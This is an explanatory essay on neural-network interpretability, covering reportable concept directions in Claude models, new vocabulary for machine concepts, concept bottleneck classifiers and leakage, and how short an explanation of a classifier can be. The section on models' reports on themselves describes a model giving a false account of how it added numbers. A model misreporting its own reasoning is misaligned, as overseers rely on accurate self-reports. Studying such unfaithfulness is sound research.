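For example, the researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence about how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its direction was active in the middle layers. When they replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar prompts, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70% of the time with Sonnet 4.5.

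About 25 of these directions are typically active at once. Together they never explained more than 10% of the variance in a layer's activations beyond what random directions would. The researchers also split each vector that represents a single concept into a part made of these directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance, which makes it about a quarter as long as the whole vector, since variance is proportional to the square of length.

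That small part largely determines what the model can report. In one test, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping only the small parts of two concept vectors moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainders were swapped.

The model uses much more than it can report. When researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as it read a Spanish passage, it named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. Yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. In another test, the model continued a text whose lines were all about the same length, and broke its own lines in roughly the right places. A number appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked for the length of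 a line, and changing that number altered the answer but not where the model broke its lines.

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the ten most active directions at each position across many layers. The model could still classify a text's sentiment and judge whether a sentence was acceptable English, but heavy suppression reduced its accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step to nearly zero. Anthropic, where the researchers work, summarises this as the reportable part not being involved in most of what a language model does.

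Recognising a cat seems closer to judging a sentence than to working out how many legs a spider has. If chat models handle pictures the way they handle text, a model could report the word "cat" without being able to report the processing that led to it. This is only an analogy, since most of the experiments used text.

The 10% figure also doesn't mean that people could never describe the other 90%. The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, and Barez and colleagues point out that a word like "photoperiodism" may consist of several. The lens's results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Some of what the model doesn't report is easy for people to name. For example, "the number of characters in this line" clearly describes what the model used to break its lines, and researchers could write that description without relying on the model's reports.

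### Models' reports on themselves

In 2025, Anthropic researchers asked a language model how it had added two numbers. It described the method taught at school, but its activations showed that it had used a different one. Its training text contains many descriptions of the school method, so it could produce a plausible account without any information about its own calculation. Nisbett and Wilson's students likewise gave plausible reasons for choosing Tide without knowing what had influenced their choice.

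Other reports do depend on what is happening inside the model. Gurnee and colleagues told a model that a thought might have been planted in its activations, and then added the direction for a word such as "lightning" while the model read the prompt. When they asked, it reported the right word in most trials. So a model may be able to report which concept is active and still be wrong about how it used that concept.

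The lens has a similar limit. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in turn across successive layers. This shows the order of the steps, but not how the model got from 4 and 17 to 21, which is the kind of step the false account of addition was about. In another experiment, swapping the directions for small numbers also worked poorly. Gurnee and colleagues say that the model may handle such numbers outside the reportable part, or that the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

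### New words for machine concepts

The methods so far use existing words to describe what a network has learned. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that this won't be enough. They picture two overlapping sets, M for the concepts machines have and H for those people have. Each set contains concepts the other lacks, and they expect many concepts that seem to be in both to differ on closer inspection.

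Hewitt and colleagues take their example of a concept in M alone from Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised experts with a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. The researchers suppose that the move relied on a general pattern in the position that people hadn't thought of and still don't understand.

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for such concepts. A good word is precise enough to be informative and general enough to be useful in many situations, and people can combine it with words they already have. Using a new word also helps researchers avoid premature conclusions. Researchers once found a unit that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a small M beside it, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways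 nobody has yet worked out. Researchers could label a "cat face" unit the same way.

To show that new words can work, researchers added some to a language model. The model represents each word as a vector, and they trained only the new words' vectors, leaving the model's weights unchanged. One word controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made them more varied. A third stood for what the model rates as a good answer. Anyone can put that word in a prompt and study the results to find out what it covers.

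One objection Hewitt and colleagues address is that machines' concepts will become more like ours as the machines improve. They answer that adversarial examples will probably persist and that systems with superhuman abilities are likely to widen the gap. Another objection is that a complete map of a network's circuits would make new words unnecessary. They doubt that anyone could make such a map for a large network, and note that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system without fully understanding how it works. A further objection is that a description should be exact, with as little abstraction as possible. They reply that nobody would want an account of a network in terms of its atoms.

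The most important objection to coining new words is that people can always combine existing ones into a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues agree that such a description may be possible for any concept, but say it could be as awkward as explaining what a house is every time one mentions it. New words would therefore mainly shorten explanations for people who have learned them. A one-sentence explanation isn't really short if its words take a week to learn, though the same words might then be used to explain thousands of pictures.

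People can also have a word for a concept without understanding it, as Hewitt and colleagues themselves say. Somebody could name the nameless activation in the toy network, but "it's a cat because it is high in that" would explain nothing until people learned what the name means. They might learn it from example pictures without a definition, much as the participants in Judy Borowski's experiment did. This wouldn't work for non-robust features, because people can't see them in the photographs.

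### What AlphaZero taught grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. By 2023, researchers had already found signs of familiar ideas, such as king safety, in chess programs. That year, Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, for concepts that were new to people, and developed a way to teach them.

Their pupils were four grandmasters who had each won a world championship in classical, blitz or women's chess. Hewitt and colleagues, one of whom worked on the study, report that the teaching succeeded. They think the pupils' strength mattered, because people can learn only what is close to what they already know. A casual player would probably not have understood the same lessons.

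So people can learn a concept that was unfamiliar to everyone. But Schut and colleagues chose concepts that looked teachable, so their success doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's other concepts people could learn. A grandmaster can also check a new idea by playing out the moves. Someone who learned a new concept from a cat classifier would have to check it on pictures, which they could do only if the concept referred to something people can see or measure.

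### Explanatory Optimism and alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a similar picture of two sets, and add a third inside the machine's set for what they call alien concepts. These affect what a network does, but no human could ever understand them. AlphaZero's chess concepts were not alien in this sense, because the grandmasters learned them. If a network depended heavily on alien concepts, no explanation of it could be both complete and understandable.

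Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the belief that this won't happen the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It concerns intelligences that contain implicit explanations of the world and fall within some "explanatory complexity class", a term that Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything that is important for the behaviour of such an intelligence. The weak form is that they can understand most of it. In both forms, people may use notes, tools and good explanations, and take as much time as they need.

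They acknowledge that they offer no argument for either form, and present the principle as a conjecture that interpretability research depends on. If even the weak form is false, they think researchers should consider working on something else.

They compare it with the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory. Perhaps some minds can likewise understand any other mind of their class. The comparison makes the idea clearer but doesn't support it much, because people can already simulate an image classifier by doing the sums, without understanding how it recognises a cat.

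The weak form also needs a way to measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention variance explained as one possibility, but that could mislead. In the experiments on Claude, a part with less than a tenth of a concept's variance had far more influence on the model's reports than all the rest. Somebody could therefore explain 90% of the variance and miss what determines the answer. Measuring how much of the network's behaviour an explanation predicts would be better, but the result would depend on which inputs and changes the researchers tried.

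The principle is also hard to refute. If researchers fail to explain a feature, it may be alien, or they may not have found the right explanation yet, as Biederman hadn't during his years of looking at chicks. A success is easier to recognise, but it shows only that one particular concept wasn't alien.

In image classifiers, the faint patterns behind adversarial examples are the most obvious candidates for concepts alien to humans. But nobody has shown that people can't understand them, and researchers may yet find a way to measure and describe them, as they have for ultraviolet light, which people can't see.

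## Classifiers made to decide through named concepts

Designers can choose the words first and build a classifier that must decide through them, instead of looking for words that fit a classifier after its training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a general way to do this. The network turns a picture into one score for each concept on a list, such as "long snout" or "striped coat". A last step computes the class from these scores alone, hence the name "bottleneck".

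People decide in advance what to measure, as they did with the hand-engineered features of older cat detectors. But the network learns to score a concept such as "long snout" from pictures that people have labelled, instead of using a formula someone wrote.

### Correcting a score

Suppose a bottleneck model distinguishes cats from foxes using three concepts, each with a score between 0 and 1. Its last step multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts 1. The model outputs "fox" if the total is above zero. Its input is a picture of a tabby cat sniffing the camera lens, which makes the cat's snout look long.

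| Concept | Score | Weight | Adds to total | With the snout score corrected to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long snout | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 | 0 |
| Bushy tail | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Striped coat | 0.6 | −3 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Constant | | | −1 | −1 |
| Total | | | 1.2 | −2.4 |

A total of 1.2 corresponds to a 77% probability of "fox". A reader can see from the table that the snout score decided the answer and, by looking at the cat, that the score is wrong. Setting that score to zero changes the answer to "cat", with a probability of 92%. The reader couldn't make this correction in an ordinary network, because they wouldn't know which activation to change.

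Koh and colleagues tested such corrections on a network that graded arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts. Replacing the network's scores for two of the concepts with a radiologist's cut the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3.

Even without corrections, the bottleneck was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network on the x-rays. It was less accurate on photographs of 200 bird species, where it used 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. An ordinary network got 17.5% of the birds wrong. A bottleneck got 24.0% wrong when its two steps learned separately, with the last step learning from people's concept labels instead of the network's scores. Training both steps together reduced the error to 19.9%, because the scores could then differ from the labels wherever this helped to identify the species.

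The labels for individual birds contained many mistakes, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels. If most crows in the collection were labelled as having black wings, they gave all crows that label. A network could therefore predict "black wings" correctly by recognising that the bird was a crow.

### Concepts without hand labels

Labelling over a hundred concepts by hand is feasible for 11,788 photographs of birds, but hardly feasible for the more than a million images in ImageNet. In 2023, Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues introduced a "label-free" bottleneck, in which a language model lists the concepts and an image-text model guides the network's training to score them. This made bottlenecks practical for ImageNet, but the lists included things a picture can't show, such as "loud music".

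*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) added a check that each concept appears in the training pictures. A program that finds objects from a verbal description searches the pictures for each concept and draws a box around any match. The method discards concepts that never get a box. On the bird photographs, about 72% of the program's detections agreed with people's labels, and it found 97% of the concepts that people had marked.

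Both methods still start from concepts that a language model predicts will matter. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a sparse autoencoder to extract concepts from a trained classifier. GPT-4.1 names each entry in the autoencoder's dictionary from ten pictures that activate it and ten that don't. De Santis and colleagues treat this name as a hypothesis, so they don't use the entry itself as the concept. GPT-4.1 labels up to about 1,000 pictures by whether they fit the name, and a new layer learns to predict those labels. For ImageNet, this labelling cost about $370.

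GPT-4.1's labels for the bird photographs agreed with people's labels 69% of the time when it was given 25 pictures at once, and 74% when it was given them one by one. Some of the disagreement comes from the human labels, which are also unreliable.

### How many concepts a decision needs

A bottleneck with thousands of concepts doesn't give a short explanation, even if every concept is named correctly. Srivastava and colleagues therefore measure the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with a non-zero weight for each class. If "cat" uses four concepts, "dog" five and "fox" six, the average is five. A penalty on the weights during training pushes most of them to zero. Researchers start with a very strong penalty and gradually weaken it until the average reaches the number they want.

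Without a strict limit, the lists are much longer. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) reports averages between 25 and 34 concepts per class for four kinds of bottleneck on five image datasets. Showing only the top of such a list can be very misleading. Srivastava and colleagues kept the five largest weights for each bird species and deleted the rest. This changed 49% of the label-free bottleneck's decisions, and 81% and 98% of the decisions made by two others. Only 0.12% of decisions changed for their own bottleneck, which was trained with a limit of five.

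The table below gives ImageNet accuracy for bottlenecks built on a ResNet-50. Both teams published accuracy at a limit of five and average accuracy over limits of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. The last column follows from those two figures. The random bottleneck in the first row was not trained on any concept, and each of its "concepts" is an arbitrary mixture of activations.

| Bottleneck | Limit of 5 concepts per class | Average for limits of 10 to 30 |
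|---|---|---|
| Random | 41.5% | 66.1% |
| Label-free (2023) | 60.3% | 69.4% |
| Srivastava and colleagues (2024) | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| De Santis and colleagues (2026) | 71.2% | 73.4% |

An ordinary ResNet-50 is right 76.2% of the time. With five concepts per class, the two newer designs are three to five percentage points less accurate, and allowing many more concepts recovers only one or two of those points. Taken at face value, these results strongly support the idea that a network's decisions can be explained simply in human terms, since most people could read five reasons in a few seconds.

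But the list covers only one class. With a limit of five concepts per class, De Santis and colleagues' bottleneck uses 2,343 different concepts and about 5,000 weights for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Reading out the last step alone would take about 14 hours at ten seconds per weight.

A limit per class can also be too strict. An ImageNet pineapple may be growing in a field or lying peeled on a plate, and five concepts may not cover both. De Santis and colleagues therefore also count the concepts used in each decision. A concept's contribution is its score times its weight, ignoring the sign, and they count how many of the largest contributions it takes to reach 95% of the total. If five concepts contribute 4.0, 2.0, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is 8.0 and the three largest add up to 7.6, which is 95%, so the count is three. With an average of five concepts per decision, accuracy on ImageNet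 was 72.2%, one percentage point higher than with five per class.

Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, asked how short the list of concepts for a whole task can be. They start with a large dictionary of unnamed entries and an ordinary classifier as the teacher. Their program repeatedly adds the entry that best accounts for the remaining differences between the bottleneck's answers and the teacher's. The final training cuts the list off at random points so that the last step learns to work with only the first few concepts, and the entries are named after that.

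The bottleneck reached 90% of its full accuracy with 27 concepts or fewer on ten easily distinguished classes, on ten dog breeds, and on a mixture of 20 animals and machines. For skin lesions, it needed 135 concepts to reach 90%, even though there were only seven classes, and more than twice as many to reach 98%. The number also varied between single pictures, as the bottleneck was 90% confident of a gorilla after two concepts and of a boxer dog after three, but needed 14 to be 95% confident of a polar bear.

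These counts leave open whether every concept has an accurate name. Stammer and colleagues name the concepts automatically and recommend that a person check the names, which is realistic for a few dozen concepts but not for thousands.

### A score that carries more than its name

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage. A score called "whiskers" can contain information unrelated to whiskers, and the last step can use that information.

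Cats and foxes both have whiskers, so a score that measured only whiskers wouldn't help to tell them apart. But suppose the score also depends slightly on the fur, and the network gives cats 0.92 and foxes 0.90. The last step can subtract 0.91 and multiply by 200, which gives 2 for cats and −2 for foxes. The classifier is then 88% confident of the right answer in both cases. Its explanation, "because of the whiskers", is short and in ordinary words, but the difference between the scores came from the fur.

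Andrei Margeloiu and colleagues raised this problem in 2021. They used saliency maps to find which parts of a picture affected the concept scores, and these parts didn't match what the names suggested. Koh and colleagues had already seen a related failure. When they trained both steps together and put little emphasis on the concept labels, correcting the scores on knee x-rays made the grades slightly worse, evidently because the last step had learned to use something other than what the labels meant.

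With enough concepts, the names needn't have any connection to the task. Suppose a layer has two activations, *a* and *b*, and someone gives the name "pizza" to *a* + *b* and "violin" to *a* − *b*. Half the sum of the two scores is *a* and half their difference is *b*, so the last step can recover both activations and decide exactly as an ordinary classifier would. Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version of this. If *k* random concepts replace *d* activations, a last step that sees only the concepts can imitate any weighted sum of the activations with an expected squared error of at most

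λ(1 − *k*/*d*)‖*w*‖²

where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The bound falls steadily as *k* grows and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as activations. This explains an earlier experiment by An Yan and colleagues, in which large sets of random words did about as well as carefully chosen concepts.

A limit on the number of concepts reduces leakage, because the last step can no longer combine hundreds of scores to recover the activations. On ImageNet, the random bottleneck's accuracy fell to 41.5% at a limit of five. The limit worked badly on birds, where the random bottleneck still reached 68.9%, well ahead of the label-free bottleneck's 53.5%. The underlying network had already learned to recognise these species, so even a few arbitrary mixtures of its activations carried a lot of information about them.

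De Santis and colleagues found another leak in Srivastava and colleagues' bottleneck. When they replaced its bird concepts with meaningless phrases such as "bird pizza", the model still came close to the ordinary network's accuracy with only one or two concepts per decision. This happened because the labelling program searched for a concept only in pictures of the species for which the language model had proposed it. If "bird pizza" is listed only for crows, only pictures of crows can get that label, so learning to predict it amounts to learning to recognise crows.

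When De Santis and colleagues had the program search for every concept in every picture, accuracy with five concepts per decision was 69.1%. Their own bottleneck reached 73.7%, compared with 76.7% for the ordinary network. The 73.2% for Srivastava and colleagues in the ImageNet table may therefore be partly due to leakage, and the 71.2% below it is probably the better estimate of accuracy with five concepts and no leakage.

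De Santis and colleagues say that limiting the number of concepts doesn't eliminate leakage. With ten or more concepts per decision, random phrases did about as well as real concepts at classifying birds. With three to five, the real concepts did better, but the random phrases still did far better than chance. They suggest trying additional bottleneck layers.

Their results with a weaker labelling model also indicate that meaning matters more when the list is short. They replaced GPT-4.1 with an open model that gave vaguer names and poorer labels. With five concepts per decision, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 72.2% to 56.8%. With averages of 10 to 30 concepts per decision, it fell only from about 74% to 71%. The weaker model also produced fewer distinct concepts, which may explain part of the loss.

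Another remedy is to turn each score into a yes or no. In the example, 0.92 and 0.90 would both become "yes", so the score would no longer distinguish cats from foxes. Stammer and colleagues found that their method also works with yes-or-no scores, but usually needs more concepts to reach the same accuracy. Training the last step on people's labels, as Koh and colleagues did in their separate training, also helps because the extra information is then absent during learning. The bird bottleneck trained this way made more mistakes than the one trained jointly, but some of the joint version's advantage may have come from leakage.

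### Descriptions and random words

A related test uses image-text models without a bottleneck. In 2022, Sachit Menon and Carl Vondrick asked a language model what each class looks like and added the answers to the texts that CLIP compares with the picture. They replaced the single text "a photo of a cat" with several, such as "cat, which has whiskers" and "cat, which has pointed ears", and averaged their similarity to the picture. This improved accuracy, and the descriptions also seemed to explain each classification, since anyone could see which of them fitted the picture best.

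In *Waffling around for Performance* (2023), Karsten Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters, which worked about as well. Srivastava and colleagues also note this result.

Averaging can explain how adding nonsense words to the class texts helps. Suppose a picture of a cat has a similarity of 0.26 to the plain text for "cat" and 0.27 to the plain text for "fox", because of a quirk in the wording. With four longer texts for each class, the similarities might be 0.27, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.28 for "cat", and 0.27, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.26 for "fox". The averages are 0.28 and 0.26, so the answer is now correct. The added words only have to vary the text a little for the quirks to partly cancel out.

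Menon and Vondrick showed that longer texts can make a better classifier, but not that the classifier uses what the texts describe. Roth and colleagues showed that most of the gain doesn't depend on the meaning of the descriptions. Their result doesn't rule out that CLIP uses meaning, because every text still contained the class name. They also found that naming a broader category can help when a class name is ambiguous, such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine.

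Random words work for a different reason in a concept bottleneck, where a trained last step extracts hidden information from the scores. In both cases, a classifier can display sensible words next to a correct answer without using their meaning. Replacing the words with random ones is an easy way to test for this, and any claim that a classifier decides by descriptions should pass that test.

### From the pixels to "whiskers"

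If a bottleneck had no leakage, the explanation of its last step would be short, faithful and in ordinary words. But that explanation would take the score for "whiskers" as given, without covering how a neural network produced it.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) defines a classifier as interpretable to a person if translating its answer into words always gives the same result as translating the input into words and working out the answer from those. Nobody could check this for every picture, since even a 10-by-10 grid of black or white pixels has about 10^30 possible forms. A bottleneck of three yes-or-no concepts has only eight combinations, which a person could check in a minute.

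The check is valid only if each name applies to the same pictures before and after translation. If "whiskers" gets a high score for furry animals without whiskers, all eight combinations may look right even though the explanation is wrong. The bottleneck makes the answer depend only on the scores, but it can't guarantee that each score measures the concept it is named after.

An experiment by Koh and colleagues suggests how the concept scores can go wrong. They pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared against one kind of background in training and a different kind in testing. An ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test pictures, and the bottlenecks between 48% and 50%. The bottlenecks did better because several species with different backgrounds share a concept such as "black wings". Still, about 7% of their concept scores were wrong, compared with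 3% on the original photographs. Some scores for wings and beaks probably depended on the background, though the pasted pictures may also just be harder.

De Santis and colleagues tested their concept scores on ImageNet pictures that GPT-4.1 had labelled as showing or not showing a concept. In a random pair with one picture of each kind, the picture labelled as showing the concept scored higher 89% of the time. For the worst tenth of the concepts, the figure was 78%. GPT-4.1 also supplied the training labels, so these results show that the network can learn those labels, but not that it relies on what people would look for. De Santis and colleagues say there is still no systematic way to find out whether a network has learned a concept as intended or through something that accompanies it, because concept prediction "remains a black-box".

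That black box contains most of the classifier's weights. In their ImageNet bottleneck, a picture passes through a network with about 25.6 million weights, then a concept layer with 5.4 million, and finally the roughly 5,000 weights that people can read.

A bottleneck is also of limited use for understanding an existing classifier, because it explains a new one. Akash and colleagues make this objection to the whole approach. De Santis and colleagues try to stay close to the original classifier by using its own features. But with five concepts per class, their version is five percentage points less accurate on ImageNet, so it must give a different answer on at least about one picture in 20.

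Designers could apply the same method to "whiskers", making the network compute it from simpler named concepts such as "thin pale lines" and "beside a nose". Each of those would need an explanation in turn, and designers would have fewer words for the concepts at each earlier step, as with the units in AlexNet's first layer.

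## How short an explanation of a classifier can be

An explanation that goes from pixels to "whiskers" to "cat" has to cover far more than the five concepts in a bottleneck's last step. Nobody has written one for a whole classifier, so we don't know how long it would be. But researchers have found roughly how small a working classifier can be, and have proved theorems about what a short explanation must leave out and how hard one is to find.

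### Short code and long networks

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People who work on neural networks understand this code and teach it to students. Training then produces millions of weights that anyone can inspect, but Lillicrap and Kording say that neither they nor anyone they know can explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

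They think the difference is compressibility, or how far people can shorten a system's description and still have it perform the task. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet by their count a player needs only three rules to be unbeatable. Nobody has found a compact way to judge a position in Go. People have long tried to put the game into instructional books, largely without success, because any small set of rules leaves out a lot about how to play better.

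Lillicrap and Kording trace this partly to the number of possible games. Even counting only plausible games of Go, with 100 options for each of 800 moves, they get 10^1600. Knowledge that rules out half of them still leaves 5 × 10^1599, so it hardly helps.

But a game can have more possibilities than that and still have a short rule for winning. In a simple version of Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of two heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If both heaps start with a million counters, there are far more than 10^1600 possible games, but the second player can always win by making the heaps equal again after each of the first player's moves. Go seems hard to compress because nobody has found a regularity like this in its good moves.

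Lillicrap and Kording expect the same difficulty with pictures, because the world is irregular. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. None of these facts follows from the others, so a person has to learn each one separately. On this view, most of the information in a trained network comes from its training pictures, so a better notation won't make it short.

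Lillicrap and Kording therefore prefer to explain how a network learns. Its architecture, loss function and learning rule fit into a few small equations, and knowing them is more useful to an engineer than having only the trained network. Someone who had a trained ImageNet network but didn't know how training works could do little with it except sort pictures into the same 1,000 classes. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists likewise study how brains learn to work before asking how they work.

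That is good advice for people who want to build or change networks, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a particular network relies on. A complete record of the training wouldn't show, for example, that a classifier labels everything orange as a basketball.

Lillicrap and Kording also say they would change their minds if researchers developed an intermediate language in which they could write a powerful image classifier directly, without training it. This standard is stricter than the one a simple story has to meet, because a person can follow an account of how something works without being able to build it. The hand-written curve detector meets the standard for ten units of InceptionV1, but nobody has met it for a whole classifier.

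They admit that people may eventually understand a network trained on ImageNet, since many things that once seemed impossible have happened. It should at least be easier than understanding a brain, because researchers have all the information about the network and can run any experiment on it. But they also think that understanding it may be impossible, in which case researchers could try to prove that it is.

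### The smallest classifiers, measured in words

Lillicrap and Kording, citing research from 2015 to 2018, say that nobody could readily compress an ImageNet network below about 100,000 parameters, most of them weights. They add that people cannot understand even these small networks in any meaningful sense.

If each of the network's 100,000 parameters takes 8 bits, or one byte, the total is 100 kilobytes. An English word and the space after it take up about six bytes, so a text file of that size would hold about 17,000 words. This understates the length, because readers of English can often guess the next letter, and by a common rough estimate each letter carries only about one bit of information. The network's 800,000 bits would then need about 800,000 letters, or 130,000 words. That is the length of a long novel and would take about nine hours to read at 250 words a minute.

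The network in this calculation recognises 1,000 classes, but explaining only how it recognises cats would take more than an equal share of the total, which is 130 words, or a paragraph. The classes share much of the network, such as the units for edges, curves and fur, and a detector for cats alone would still need most of these units.

Engineers have built many detectors that recognise a single class, because cheap devices such as doorbells need to detect people. In 2019 Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues published Visual Wake Words, a collection of pictures for testing such detectors. According to *MicroNets* (2020), a picture counts as showing a person if the person fills at least 0.5% of it, which is a patch of about 16 by 16 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224. An accompanying contest limited the detector to 250 kilobytes, and the winning detector had 242,000 parameters, according to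 *RNNPool* (2020).

Some later detectors are smaller. The table shows three of those listed in *Pex* (2022), with their sizes converted into words at one bit per letter.

| Size of person detector | Correct answers | Equivalent in English words |
|---|---|---|
| 101 kB | 83.8% | 135,000 |
| 128 kB | 86.7% | 171,000 |
| 606 kB | 89.1% | 808,000 |

A detector for one class can therefore be far smaller than an ordinary network, but these detectors are no smaller than the limit that Lillicrap and Kording give for all 1,000 classes. The comparison is loose because a person who fills only 0.5% of the picture is hard to detect, and the smallest ImageNet networks may have lost a lot of accuracy. The designers also wanted to fit their detectors onto a chip and had no reason to look for the smallest possible one. The reference detector in *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021) takes 325 kilobytes to reach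 about 86% accuracy on a slightly different version of the pictures, and the 128-kilobyte detector roughly matches that accuracy.

This kind of test can also be used for things other than people. *Wake Vision* (2024) notes that the code behind Visual Wake Words can produce similar collections for other objects in the same set of photographs, which includes cats.

Compression has also improved for the full 1,000 classes. *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (2022), a review, reports 72% to 73% accuracy on ImageNet for networks that run on microcontrollers, the small chips in household appliances. An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches 76.2% with about 25.6 million weights. Much of a large network's size apparently adds little accuracy, but even the compressed networks are still far longer than a page.

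The word counts measure information, not how easy an explanation would be to read. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that understanding and compression are closely related. Anyone who knows a pendulum's equation and starting position can reproduce a long list of its positions over an hour, and also understands the pendulum. A zip file is also shorter than the original, but it isn't obvious that anyone understands it better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that an explanation has to compress in a way that helps people understand.

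A description of a network can be short and exact without explaining how the network recognises a cat. Anyone who has the ImageNet pictures can rebuild the network from its training code and random starting values, provided the computer repeats every step precisely. If another short program generates the starting values, the whole description could fit on a few pages.

A compressed classifier is also a different network from the original, so even a readable explanation of it might not accurately describe the original.

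### What a shorter explanation has to get wrong

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that for any classifier, an explanation that is simpler by more than a small fixed margin must give a different answer to at least one input. The proof treats both the classifier and the explanation as functions that assign an answer to every possible input. It measures how simple a function is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it.

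The proof is by contradiction. If the explanation gave the same answer as the classifier every time, its program would also compute the classifier. The classifier would then have a program shorter than its shortest one, which is impossible.

This rules out an explanation that is both simpler than the classifier and perfect, but it rules out little else. The one input that the explanation gets wrong could be a picture of static that no camera will ever take. A one-page rule could match a network on every photograph of an animal in the world without contradicting the theorem. Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so we can't tell whether the shortest program equivalent to a network with 25 million weights is a tenth as long as the network or a thousandth.

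For some functions, every short explanation is inaccurate. Take a function of 20 yes-or-no inputs that gives a random answer for each of the roughly one million combinations. The answers have no pattern, so an explanation can do little except list them. Rao states that even an explanation nearly as long as the full list would be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. That can't be right, because someone could list 90% of the answers, guess the rest, and be wrong on only about 5% of inputs. The counting argument in the proof does establish the one-quarter bound for explanations less than about 18% as long as the list.

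A useful cat classifier gives mostly correct answers for photographs that weren't in its training set, which it couldn't do without having learned some regularities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this as a reason to expect that networks have some structure that an explanation could compress, though we can't infer from it how much.

Rao also considers smooth functions, whose output changes only slightly when the input changes slightly. One way to describe such a function is to divide the range of each input into, say, ten steps and list one answer for every combination. That takes 100 answers for two inputs and a million for six. For a picture made of 1.44 million numbers, it would take 10^1,440,000 answers.

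Rao's conclusion that classifiers with many inputs are especially hard to explain applies to the worst case. A function that labels every input "cat" is perfectly smooth and takes one sentence to describe. A neural network's list of weights is already far shorter than a table of its outputs for every possible input. Rao also notes that real data usually occupy only a small, structured part of all possible inputs.

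An explanation of one region can be simpler, because it only has to match the classifier on inputs close to a particular picture. According to Rao, the length of such an explanation grows only slowly as the required accuracy increases. The argument is sound for very small regions, where the classifier's output hardly changes and the explanation can be "about 65% cat for anything this similar", which is accurate but gives no reason. For larger regions, the proof does not count the space needed to store the different answers.

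### The work of finding a short explanation

A short explanation could exist but take too long to find. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how much computation it takes to explain a single decision. One kind of explanation they consider is a sufficient reason, a set of input values that fixes the answer whatever the other inputs are.

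A simple classifier might add 4 for pointed ears, 2 for whiskers and 1 for stripes, subtract 3 for a long snout, and output "cat" if the total is at least 1. For a picture of an animal with pointed ears, whiskers and stripes but no long snout, the total is 7. "Pointed ears" is a sufficient reason for the output "cat", because even with a long snout and no whiskers or stripes, the total would be 4 − 3 = 1. "Whiskers" isn't a sufficient reason, because with a long snout and no pointed ears or stripes, the total would be 2 − 3 = −1.

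In a weighted sum like this one, a program can quickly find the shortest sufficient reason by starting with the inputs that matter most. In a neural network, how much one input matters can depend on all the others, so this shortcut fails. A set of 20 inputs has about a million subsets, and the program may have to test each subset against every possible setting of the remaining inputs.

The table gives the results for three kinds of model. "Fast" means the number of steps grows moderately with the size of the model. "Hard" means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

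| Model | Checking a proposed reason | Finding the shortest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Fast | Fast |
| Decision diagram (a generalised decision tree) | Fast | Hard |
| Neural network | Hard | Probably harder still |

These results support the common belief that neural networks are harder to explain than simpler models. They assume that all inputs are yes or no, and "hard" refers to the worst cases, so a particular network may be easy to explain. Barceló and colleagues state these assumptions and do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability.

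A sufficient reason is also stricter than an everyday reason. If the pixels around the ears are a sufficient reason, the network must answer "cat" even if somebody fills the rest of the picture with a dog's face or a pattern designed to mislead it. The shortest sufficient reason for a real photograph may therefore include most of the picture. Someone who says "because of the ears" assumes the rest of the picture looks roughly as it does now.

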